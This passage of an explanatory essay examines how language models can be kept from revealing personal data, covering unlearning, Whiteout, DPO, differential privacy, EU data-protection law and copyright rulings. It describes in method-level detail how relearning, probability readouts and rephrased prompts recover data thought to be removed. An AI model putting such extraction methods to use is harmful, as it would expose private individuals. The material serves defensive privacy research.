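Yang and colleagues looked for the cause inside the models. They estimated each neuron's influence on an answer by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the answer's probability. A positive result means the neuron makes the correct answer more likely. Most positive influences remained after unlearning, though they should have shrunk if the fact had been erased. New negative influences developed and cancelled them. Further training disrupts this cancellation, and the model gives the answer again.

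The cancellation can also go too far. When the researchers read out the middle and later layers of a model treated with gradient difference, the correct answer ranked above a random wrong one only about 20% of the time. The figure would be 50% if the model didn't know the answer. An attacker could therefore look for the answer that is suspiciously improbable, as with a reward that penalises only Varnham's true number. Yang and colleagues' own method, which penalises the growth of negative influences, brought the figure close to 50%. It also held recovery on the Qwen model to 4.8% after training on a tenth of the facts, although training on three tenths raised recovery to 29.4%.

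PrivUn reports that in a model treated with NPO, internal representations stayed over 98% similar to the original model's until layer 24 of 28. Most of the model therefore processed a question about someone's email address much as it had before, and the change came in the last few layers, just before the answer.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most developed explanation so far. A model's internal state at any moment is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. As the model reads the forget set, most of the variation in its state lies along a few dominant directions, which many texts share. Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning mainly moves the model along these directions, and that relearning often reverses more than 90% of that movement.

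Their simplified mathematical model predicts that the share of a change that relearning reverses in direction k is approximately

1 − exp(−c · σₖ² · T),

where σₖ² is the variation in that direction, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. Suppose an attack reverses 90% of the change in a dominant direction. In a direction with a hundredth of the variation, the same attack would reverse only about 2%. Ordinary unlearning therefore makes its largest changes where an attacker can undo them most cheaply.

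If that is right, unlearning should last longer when it avoids the dominant directions. Xiao and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions about cyberattacks, which the original model answered with 57.6% accuracy. A standard unlearning method lowered accuracy to 27.3%, but training on related facts brought it back to 55.8%. Removing the dominant directions from the loss hardly helped, as accuracy after this retraining was still 52.0%. It was 37.2% with an earlier technique that removes those directions from the weight updates. Combining the two methods kept it to 31.6%, with almost no loss of general knowledge. The combined result supports the explanation, but the weak effect of the new loss on its own suggests it is incomplete.

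Unlearning is also difficult because the right change to a model depends on how it learned. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, fine-tuned copies of a model on the same four datasets, varying only the position of the one they would later unlearn. Without that dataset, every copy would have had the same training, so unlearning should produce the same retrained model from each. Yet the same gradient-ascent procedure, applied to copies of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, lowered the average log-probability of the answers being unlearned by 14.9 if the model had learned them first and by 2.9 if it had learned them last.

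For a simple linear model, Yu and colleagues prove that gradient ascent makes such differences grow exponentially with the number of steps. A method that uses only the forget set therefore cannot match the retrained model in every case. Their result does not cover certified methods, methods that also use retained data, or privacy rewards. But a privacy reward, like gradient ascent, does not account for the order of training.

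### Replacing a secret with a false one

*Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a change to the weights that takes little compute can protect a secret. Whiteout picks a plausible false value, such as another birthday or an address that does not exist, has the model write roughly ten varied sentences that state it, and fine-tunes the model on those sentences in the ordinary way. It does not teach the model to refuse or to avoid a word, and the new training data need not include the true value.

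The researchers tried this on seven models with birthdays, email addresses and home addresses. Before treatment, the models usually gave the true value. Afterwards, they never gave it in 100 answers per secret, and their scores on reasoning tests barely changed. On three smaller models, the researchers then tried to recover the true values using rephrased and misleading prompts, partial knowledge of the secret, automatically optimised prompts and storage at lower precision. They also ran gradient ascent on the exact false sentences, which made the model produce gibberish. None of these attacks recovered a true value.

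Relearning also failed. The attacker knew four of five protected values and trained the model until it gave all four correctly, but it still did not produce the fifth. A membership test that had picked out the true value before treatment could no longer distinguish it from 500 random ones afterwards. Because this test uses the model's probabilities, the result is direct evidence against the worry that a hidden secret will still rank above the alternatives.

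The training objective does not ensure this, however. If the model gives the false birthday a probability of q, the loss on it is −log q, regardless of how the remaining probability is divided. Two models that give the false date 99% of the time therefore have the same loss, even if one assigns most of the remaining 1% to the true date and the other assigns it almost none. Ha and colleagues prove that making the false value more likely makes the true one less likely, but this is much weaker than proving that the true value has been removed.

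The relearning attack was also mild. It used four known values, compared with 50 examples in PrivUn and 628 facts in Deeb and Roger's tests, and each run left only one person to test. Many of the secrets had entered the models through fine-tuning, where Deeb and Roger found that unlearning looks most robust. One method they tested, training on incorrect answers, closely resembles Whiteout. It did well on birth years learned in fine-tuning but failed on facts from pretraining. In PrivUn, training on random replacement values left 65.9% of the records recoverable.

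Whiteout may still be better than these related methods, because it repeats a single false value in the model's own style instead of spreading the model's answers over many values. Deeb and Roger's test would settle the question, using hundreds of known facts from pretraining and hundreds more held back.

This protection makes the model generate confident falsehoods. The same technique needed only five sentences to make two of the models output that the White House is in Salt Lake City. Ha and colleagues did not test phone numbers, where a plausible false value may well be someone else's number.

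### Does surviving every known attack amount to removal?

A failed attack may mean that the data is gone or that the attack was too weak, and the field's history gives some reason to suspect the latter. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, a method designed to resist fine-tuning. After they searched more widely over training settings, fine-tuning the RepNoise model gave accuracy as high as fine-tuning the original model. They caution that their own test could also miss hidden facts, because training on some facts might not reveal the others if the model stored each one in a different place.

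A defence that has survived a dozen varied attacks deserves some trust, as other empirical findings do, particularly if the same attacks do equally well against a model retrained without the data. For Whiteout's invented secrets, the model from before the researchers taught it those secrets would serve as the comparison. Such a result could justify a developer in treating the risk as small. It would still apply only to the models, secrets and attacks tested, and an attacker who holds the weights can wait for a better attack.

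Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, survey the main families of gradient-based methods and conclude that none achieves true forgetting, which they define as equivalence to a retrained model. They don't think every threat requires it. For memorised personal data, they consider it enough to weaken the model's internal representation of the data, which goes further than changing the model's behaviour. By PrivUn's figures, gradient ascent and NPO don't meet even this weaker standard, and RMU meets it only with drawbacks that few developers would accept.

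A privacy reward and an unlearning method can therefore have the same weakness. RULE, gradient ascent and Whiteout have resisted attacks to very different degrees, but the evidence for each is limited to the attacks that have been tried. Retraining, certified unlearning and differential privacy come with a proof, and so does PATE, although it protects only the answers. If a company tells Varnham that its model has unlearned her number, she would need to know which of these methods it means.

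## Direct comparisons, and when suppressing outputs is enough

Most of the experiments so far tested one protection at a time, on different models and against different attacks, so their figures are hard to compare. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) compares several protections on the same models and data. In some of its tests, training a model to withhold names worked better than differential privacy.

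### Four protections on the same records

The researchers fine-tuned small models on three collections of text. One was a synthetic set of about 30,000 financial documents in seven languages, which the models learned to classify. The other two came from a Munich hospital. The models learned to extract facts about tumours from 2,553 pathology reports and to write follow-up plans for 26,306 discharge summaries. The names of real people appeared only in the input text, not in the answers the models were trained to give.

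They compared ordinary fine-tuning with four protections:

- differential privacy, with an epsilon between 2 and 8;
- UnDial, an unlearning method that trains a model on its own predictions after marking down the tokens to be forgotten;
- regularisation, which mixes the same marking-down into the fine-tuning itself;
- DPO, with the original text as the rejected continuation and a version with the names masked as the preferred one.

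DPO is the closest of the four to a privacy reward, although it learns from written pairs instead of scoring the model's own answers.

The attacker gave the model the 50 tokens that preceded a name in the training data and checked whether the model continued with that name. In a stronger version, the attacker also supplied the name's first letter. The researchers checked the model's most probable answer and, separately, 32 sampled answers. They also made a looser count that accepted any name from the dataset.

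These are the results for the discharge summaries, using the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. The task score runs from 0 to 1. The other columns give the number of names produced, with the number of different names in brackets.

| Training | Task score | Right name, 32 samples | Same, first letter given | Any name in the data | Same, first letter given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.52 | 82 (37) | 815 (205) | 1,940 (719) | 9,638 (3,974) |
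| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.71 | 71 (46) | 849 (165) | 1,604 (1,334) | 11,754 (4,453) |
| Differential privacy, epsilon 6 | 0.70 | 91 (44) | 1,109 (201) | 161 (154) | 5,624 (1,589) |
| UnDial | 0.67 | 43 (24) | 752 (139) | 1,587 (1,103) | 9,456 (3,593) |
| Regularisation | 0.68 | not reported | not reported | 5,388 (2,227) | 17,102 (6,601) |
| DPO | 0.71 | 42 (33) | 733 (115) | 1,163 (1,009) | 6,298 (2,860) |
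| Differential privacy, then DPO | 0.68 | 107 (53) | 1,098 (191) | 155 (148) | 6,108 (1,798) |

Under repeated sampling, DPO and UnDial cut the number of correct names by about 40%, while the differentially private model produced more correct names than the unprotected one. But on the looser count, with the first letter given, differential privacy reduced the number of different names by 64%, the most of any method, and DPO reduced it by 36%. Combining differential privacy with DPO kept the looser counts low but lost DPO's advantage against repeated sampling.

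On the financial documents, where the researchers report only the most probable answer, differential privacy did poorly.

| Training | Accuracy | Right names (different names) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 12.1% | 3,402 (1,758) |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 87.2% | 3,601 (1,720) |
| Differential privacy, epsilon 2 | 66.2% | 3,304 (1,654) |
| Differential privacy, epsilon 6 | 74.8% | 3,563 (1,767) |
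| UnDial | 76.2% | 2,717 (1,323) |
| Regularisation | 81.1% | 3,297 (1,534) |
| DPO | 79.2% | 2,616 (1,167) |

So little leaked from the pathology reports that the results hardly distinguish the methods. In 32 samples, the unprotected model produced 63 correct names, the differentially private one 60 and the UnDial one 56. The methods differed more in their effect on the task score, which fell from 0.86 to 0.55 with differential privacy and to 0.72 with UnDial.

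### How many of the names were guesses

The base model was never trained on these records but produced 3,402 correct names from the financial documents, and fine-tuning added only 199. Synthetic data is full of names like John Doe, and a German hospital's records are presumably full of common German names, so a model can produce many of them by chance. Most of the "leaks" in both tables are probably chance matches.

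A model with the names removed should still guess some correctly, at roughly the base model's rate. (A fairer reference would be a model fine-tuned on the same documents with every name masked, which the study doesn't include.) The DPO model produced 2,616 names, 23% fewer than the base model. DPO seems to have made the model less likely to produce names in general, including ones it could have guessed. This suppression is useful, but it isn't evidence that the model has lost the records.

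The differences between methods also shrink when the training is repeated. The researchers trained the differentially private model three times on the discharge summaries and the others five times. On average, differential privacy reduced the number of different names by 36% rather than 64%, and DPO reduced it by 31%. The counts varied by more than 1,000 names from run to run, so I would not draw conclusions from the gap between the two. The repeated runs did not cover the sampling attack, where DPO and UnDial had looked best.

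DPO's best result came from a larger model, with eight billion parameters, and is evidence that output training can substantially reduce the number of names a model reveals. On the looser count, with the first letter supplied, ordinary fine-tuning produced 7,564 names, differential privacy 6,594 and DPO 43. In 32 samples without the letter, DPO produced 14 correct names, compared with 226 for ordinary fine-tuning and 264 for differential privacy. The task score fell only from 0.74 to 0.70.

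Part of the explanation may be that the test resembled the training. DPO trained the model to leave out names when continuing passages from the documents, and the attack asked it to continue such passages. UnDial's training examples had exactly the same format as the attack. When Szep and colleagues put a short instruction before the same passages, the one-billion-parameter DPO model produced 45,124 names on the looser count, against 46,186 for ordinary fine-tuning, so DPO's advantage fell from 27% to 2%. The base model produced 45,637, which suggests that most of these names were again guesses, but the DPO model was no longer withholding many names. The researchers did not report this test for the eight-billion-parameter model.

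### A second comparison, on court records

Hughes, Duddu and colleagues (2025) controlled for guessing more carefully in *PATCH*. They fine-tuned six small models on cases from the European Court of Human Rights and sampled 10,000 texts from each without supplying any passage. Before counting leaks, they sampled 50,000 texts from the base model and excluded every name, place and ethnic label that appeared in them.

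One method finds the connections inside a model that matter most for producing personal details, and disables those that several types of detail share. In GPT-2 Medium, this cut the share of the training data's personal details that appeared in the samples from 8.5% to 1.2%, with little loss of fluency. Differential privacy at an epsilon of 8 also reduced leakage, but the models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, rose to between 1.5 and 7.9 times its former level.

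The combination did help here. Disabling connections in a differentially private model brought the share below 1% in every model tested, though some of them lost more fluency. In GPT-2 Large, about 80% of the few details that still appeared were genuine, so an attacker could trust most of what they found.

Both combinations used the protected data again in the second stage. DPO's rejected examples contained the original names, and Hughes and colleagues used passages from the court records to find the connections. Unless the second stage was also private, the epsilon from the first stage no longer covers the finished model, and leak counts do not measure this loss of coverage.

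### Why a guarantee can lose a leak count

A privacy guarantee limits how much any one record can help any attacker, while a leak count measures how often one attack succeeded. One model can therefore have a stronger guarantee than another and also a higher leak count, and both results can be correct.

An epsilon of 6 allows a probability to grow by a factor of e⁶, or about 403. If a model trained without a report would guess the surname Müller 0.1% of the time, a model trained with the report could output it up to 40% of the time without breaking the guarantee. So the proof guarantees very little protection for common names at this epsilon. It guarantees more for a random nine-digit account number, though delta then makes up most of the bound on the probability.

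The unit of privacy also matters. In these experiments each record was one document, and the same doctor may have signed hundreds. Szep and colleagues explain that differential privacy hides who contributed a record but doesn't account for whom the record is about. DPO avoided this problem because it discouraged names wherever they appeared.

The attacks were also fixed and fairly weak. The attacker saw only text, drew at most 32 samples and never trained the model further. In *PrivUn*, a DPO model that revealed no records when questioned directly leaked most of them after a little further training. If Szep and colleagues had run the same attack on their eight-billion-parameter model, the count of 43 names might have stayed the same or returned to the thousands. The limit set by differential privacy, though weak, would have held in either case.

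I think the study is good evidence about people who can only query the model. A hospital that wants to keep staff from accidentally seeing patients' names might reasonably choose DPO over differential privacy with an epsilon of 6. That choice would be harder to defend if the hospital planned to publish the model.

### Protections by access

The table compares five protections at each of the four levels of access. "Proven" means a mathematical argument covers every attack at that level. "Tested" means the only evidence is experiments with particular attacks, whatever their results. "Unprotected" means the method does nothing to limit an attacker at that level, even if some attack fails.

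| Protection | Prompts and answers | Token probabilities | Further training through a service | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy reward | Tested | Unprotected | Tested, in one design | Unprotected |
| Output filter | Tested | Unprotected | Tested | Unprotected |
| Empirical unlearning | Tested | Tested | Tested, and usually fails | Tested, and usually fails |
| Differential privacy | Proven | Proven | Proven | Proven |
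| Leaving the record out | Proven | Proven | Proven | Proven |

RULE is the only design in the first row, and its refusals survived further training, unlike those of ordinary chat models. A provider can still filter a retrained copy's answers.

The word "proven" in the last two rows needs qualifying. The limit proven under differential privacy may be too loose to give much protection, and a fact from an excluded record may still appear in other documents. Neither proof holds if the developer later trains on the protected data.

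### Leaving data out and removing duplicates

Leaving a phone number out of the training data is the easiest way to protect it strongly, because the model rarely needs it. Software can find most phone numbers by their format and delete or mask them before training. The gardening club's newsletter would lose Tilda Varnham's number and keep its advice on roses.

Names are harder to remove. Hughes and colleagues used a tool that was about 86% accurate at finding personal details. If that meant it caught 86% of the mentions of a name, each independently, it would remove every mention of someone named ten times in the data only 22% of the time (0.86¹⁰). On average, 1.4 mentions would remain. In practice the misses would cluster, since a tool that fails to recognise an unusual name once will probably miss it again.

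Removing most copies still helps a lot, particularly alongside differential privacy, whose limit tightens steeply with each copy removed. Deduplication helps less when the copies differ, as when a newsletter, a website and a forum post each give the same number in different sentences. The developer then has to search for the number itself rather than for repeated text.

None of this helps once a model has been trained. A developer who learns of the newsletter after training can leave it out of the next model's training data but must protect the current model some other way.

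### What training-data guarantees do not cover

An assistant also handles personal data that was never in its training set. A user may paste in a letter from a clinic, or the assistant may search the web or read somebody's email. ChatGPT apparently gave out Matt Novak's old phone number this way, and perfect differential privacy in training would not have prevented it.

A privacy reward can deal with such cases because it scores the answer regardless of where the data came from. The developer can simulate conversations in which the model comes across an invented person's number and reward it for not passing the number on. The main argument against output rewards is also much weaker here, because the weights hold no copy of the number for further training to recover. Someone may still talk the assistant into revealing what it has just read, so not giving it the file is safer.

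Output training can also cover facts that appear in many records, which differential privacy protects poorly. A reward that discourages giving out private people's numbers applies even if a dozen websites list Varnham's. A similar reward could discourage guessing about a person's health from data about other people.

### When European law treats a model as anonymous

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data but not to anonymous information. Whether it applies to a model's weights therefore depends on whether the model is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities that enforce the regulation, addressed this question in December 2024 at the Irish authority's request.

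The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concludes that training does not always turn personal data into anonymous statistics. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even though it no longer looks like the original. A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the likelihood of extracting their data directly from the model and the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, on purpose or by accident, are both insignificant.

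Under the opinion, authorities should consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and technology available. The opinion cites the 2023 ChatGPT extraction study, whose main attack cost $200. It also recommends that authorities be stricter with a public model than with one that only a company's employees can use.

The opinion's position on output measures is quite close to the argument about privacy rewards. According to the opinion, output measures may make it less likely that a question brings out personal data, but may do nothing about extraction by someone with direct access to the model. Among training choices, it singles out differential privacy. It also covers what developers did before training to avoid or filter personal data. Passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence only of resistance to those attacks.

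No single measure determines whether a model is anonymous, though. The opinion gives no epsilon that would be enough, and VaultGemma's guarantee might not be enough for someone whose number appeared in ten sequences. The opinion also doesn't forbid models that aren't anonymous, but their developers need a legal basis for processing the data and have to respect people's rights over it. If that basis is the company's legitimate interest, authorities weigh the interest against the harm to the people concerned, and measures that reduce the harm can count in the company's favour. Suppressing outputs may well help a developer in this way, even when it cannot make the model anonymous.

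### Two copyright cases about what weights contain

Courts have considered whether model weights contain copies of training data, but in copyright disputes rather than privacy cases. Copyright does not protect a phone number, and the rulings do not interpret the GDPR. They are relevant here because they address whether text stored in the weights counts as a copy before anyone prompts the model to produce it.

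On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI and for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians. OpenAI's models could reproduce well-known German song lyrics, and according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), users needed no deceptive prompts to get them. The court found the lyrics "reproducibly fixed" in the models and did not think it mattered exactly how memorisation works. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, it also made no difference that the lyrics were stored as probability values rather than plain text.

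*Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) explains that the court found two separate acts of copying, one in the model and one when the model gave a user the lyrics. A filter could prevent the second, but the copy in the model would remain. The court's order covers both, forbidding OpenAI to reproduce the lyrics or to store them on infrastructure in Germany. The court accepted that removing data from a trained model is difficult but left the problem to the provider. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that compliance may require a mixture of filters, licences and retraining.

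OpenAI has appealed. According to Deutschlandfunk's *Rechtsstreit* (2026), it argues that its models learn statistical relationships and do not store copies that anyone can simply call up. In July 2026, the same Munich court ruled against the music generator Suno and ordered it to pay damages, Rath (2026) reports in *Klage der Gema*. The court again treated memorisation in the model as copying. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) describes the court's comparison with JPEG and MP3 files, which also lose some of the original but are still copies.

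A week before the OpenAI ruling, the High Court in London had reached the opposite conclusion in *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025). Getty, a picture agency, argued that the image generator Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" of its photographs. The judge found that "the Model itself does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025).

The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* presents the Munich and London decisions as directly contradictory. I think the conflict is narrower. The law firm Burges Salmon points out that Getty never claimed the model stored its pictures. Getty argued that the weights were an infringing copy anyway, because making them in Britain would have infringed copyright. Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, also says the finding about storage was based on the evidence. The Munich court had lyrics that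 the model had produced almost on request. A British court with comparable evidence about a language model might decide differently.

The judge gave Getty permission to appeal. CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* describes the issue as whether a model can be an infringing copy under the British statute, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* places the Court of Appeal hearing in 2026. The court may define "infringing copy" without deciding how much a model has memorised.

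Getty had also complained about the pictures the model produced, but it dropped that claim at the end of the trial. It says it did so because Stability agreed to block the prompts in question. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* doubts this explanation, since blocking a few prompts would have gained Getty little. If Getty's account is right, suppression was enough to end the dispute about outputs, but the dispute about the weights continued.

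### Conditions for relying on suppression

Suppression is most likely to be enough when people can only send prompts and read text. The company must keep the weights to itself, return no token probabilities, and either refuse to let outsiders retrain the model or control what the retrained copies can say. A hospital's internal assistant could meet this condition. Szep and colleagues met it by keeping every model they had trained on patients' records inside the hospital's systems. A model with published weights can never meet it, and a private model stops meeting it if someone steals the weights.

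The remaining risk per question must also be very small, and somebody must have measured it. Suppose the service blocks a user after 1,000 questions about one person, and the company wants at most a 1% chance that the number leaks. The chance of a leak in each answer can then be at most about 1 in 100,000. To show this by sampling, with 95% confidence, the company would need about 300,000 answers without a leak, and that would cover only one person and one way of asking. Computing the number's probability directly from the weights takes less effort, but the company still has to choose the prompts, and an attacker may think of others. An attacker can also get around the question limit by using several accounts, since ten accounts allow 10,000 questions.

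Failures are common after updates, because the company has to repeat these checks with real records each time. A clinic can use its own patient list, but the developer of a general chatbot would first have to compile private people's phone numbers, which would create a new privacy problem.

The refusals must also treat all private people alike, so that they don't reveal whom the company wanted to protect. Suppression is a poor choice when membership in the training data is itself the secret, unless the company has good reason to think that text answers alone won't reveal it.

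How much this matters depends on the harm a leak would do. If Varnham's number is still on the club's website, a chatbot that gives it out once in 100,000 answers does her little harm. For someone who has moved to escape a violent partner, the same leak rate for their new address may be too high, and it is safest to keep the address out of the training data.
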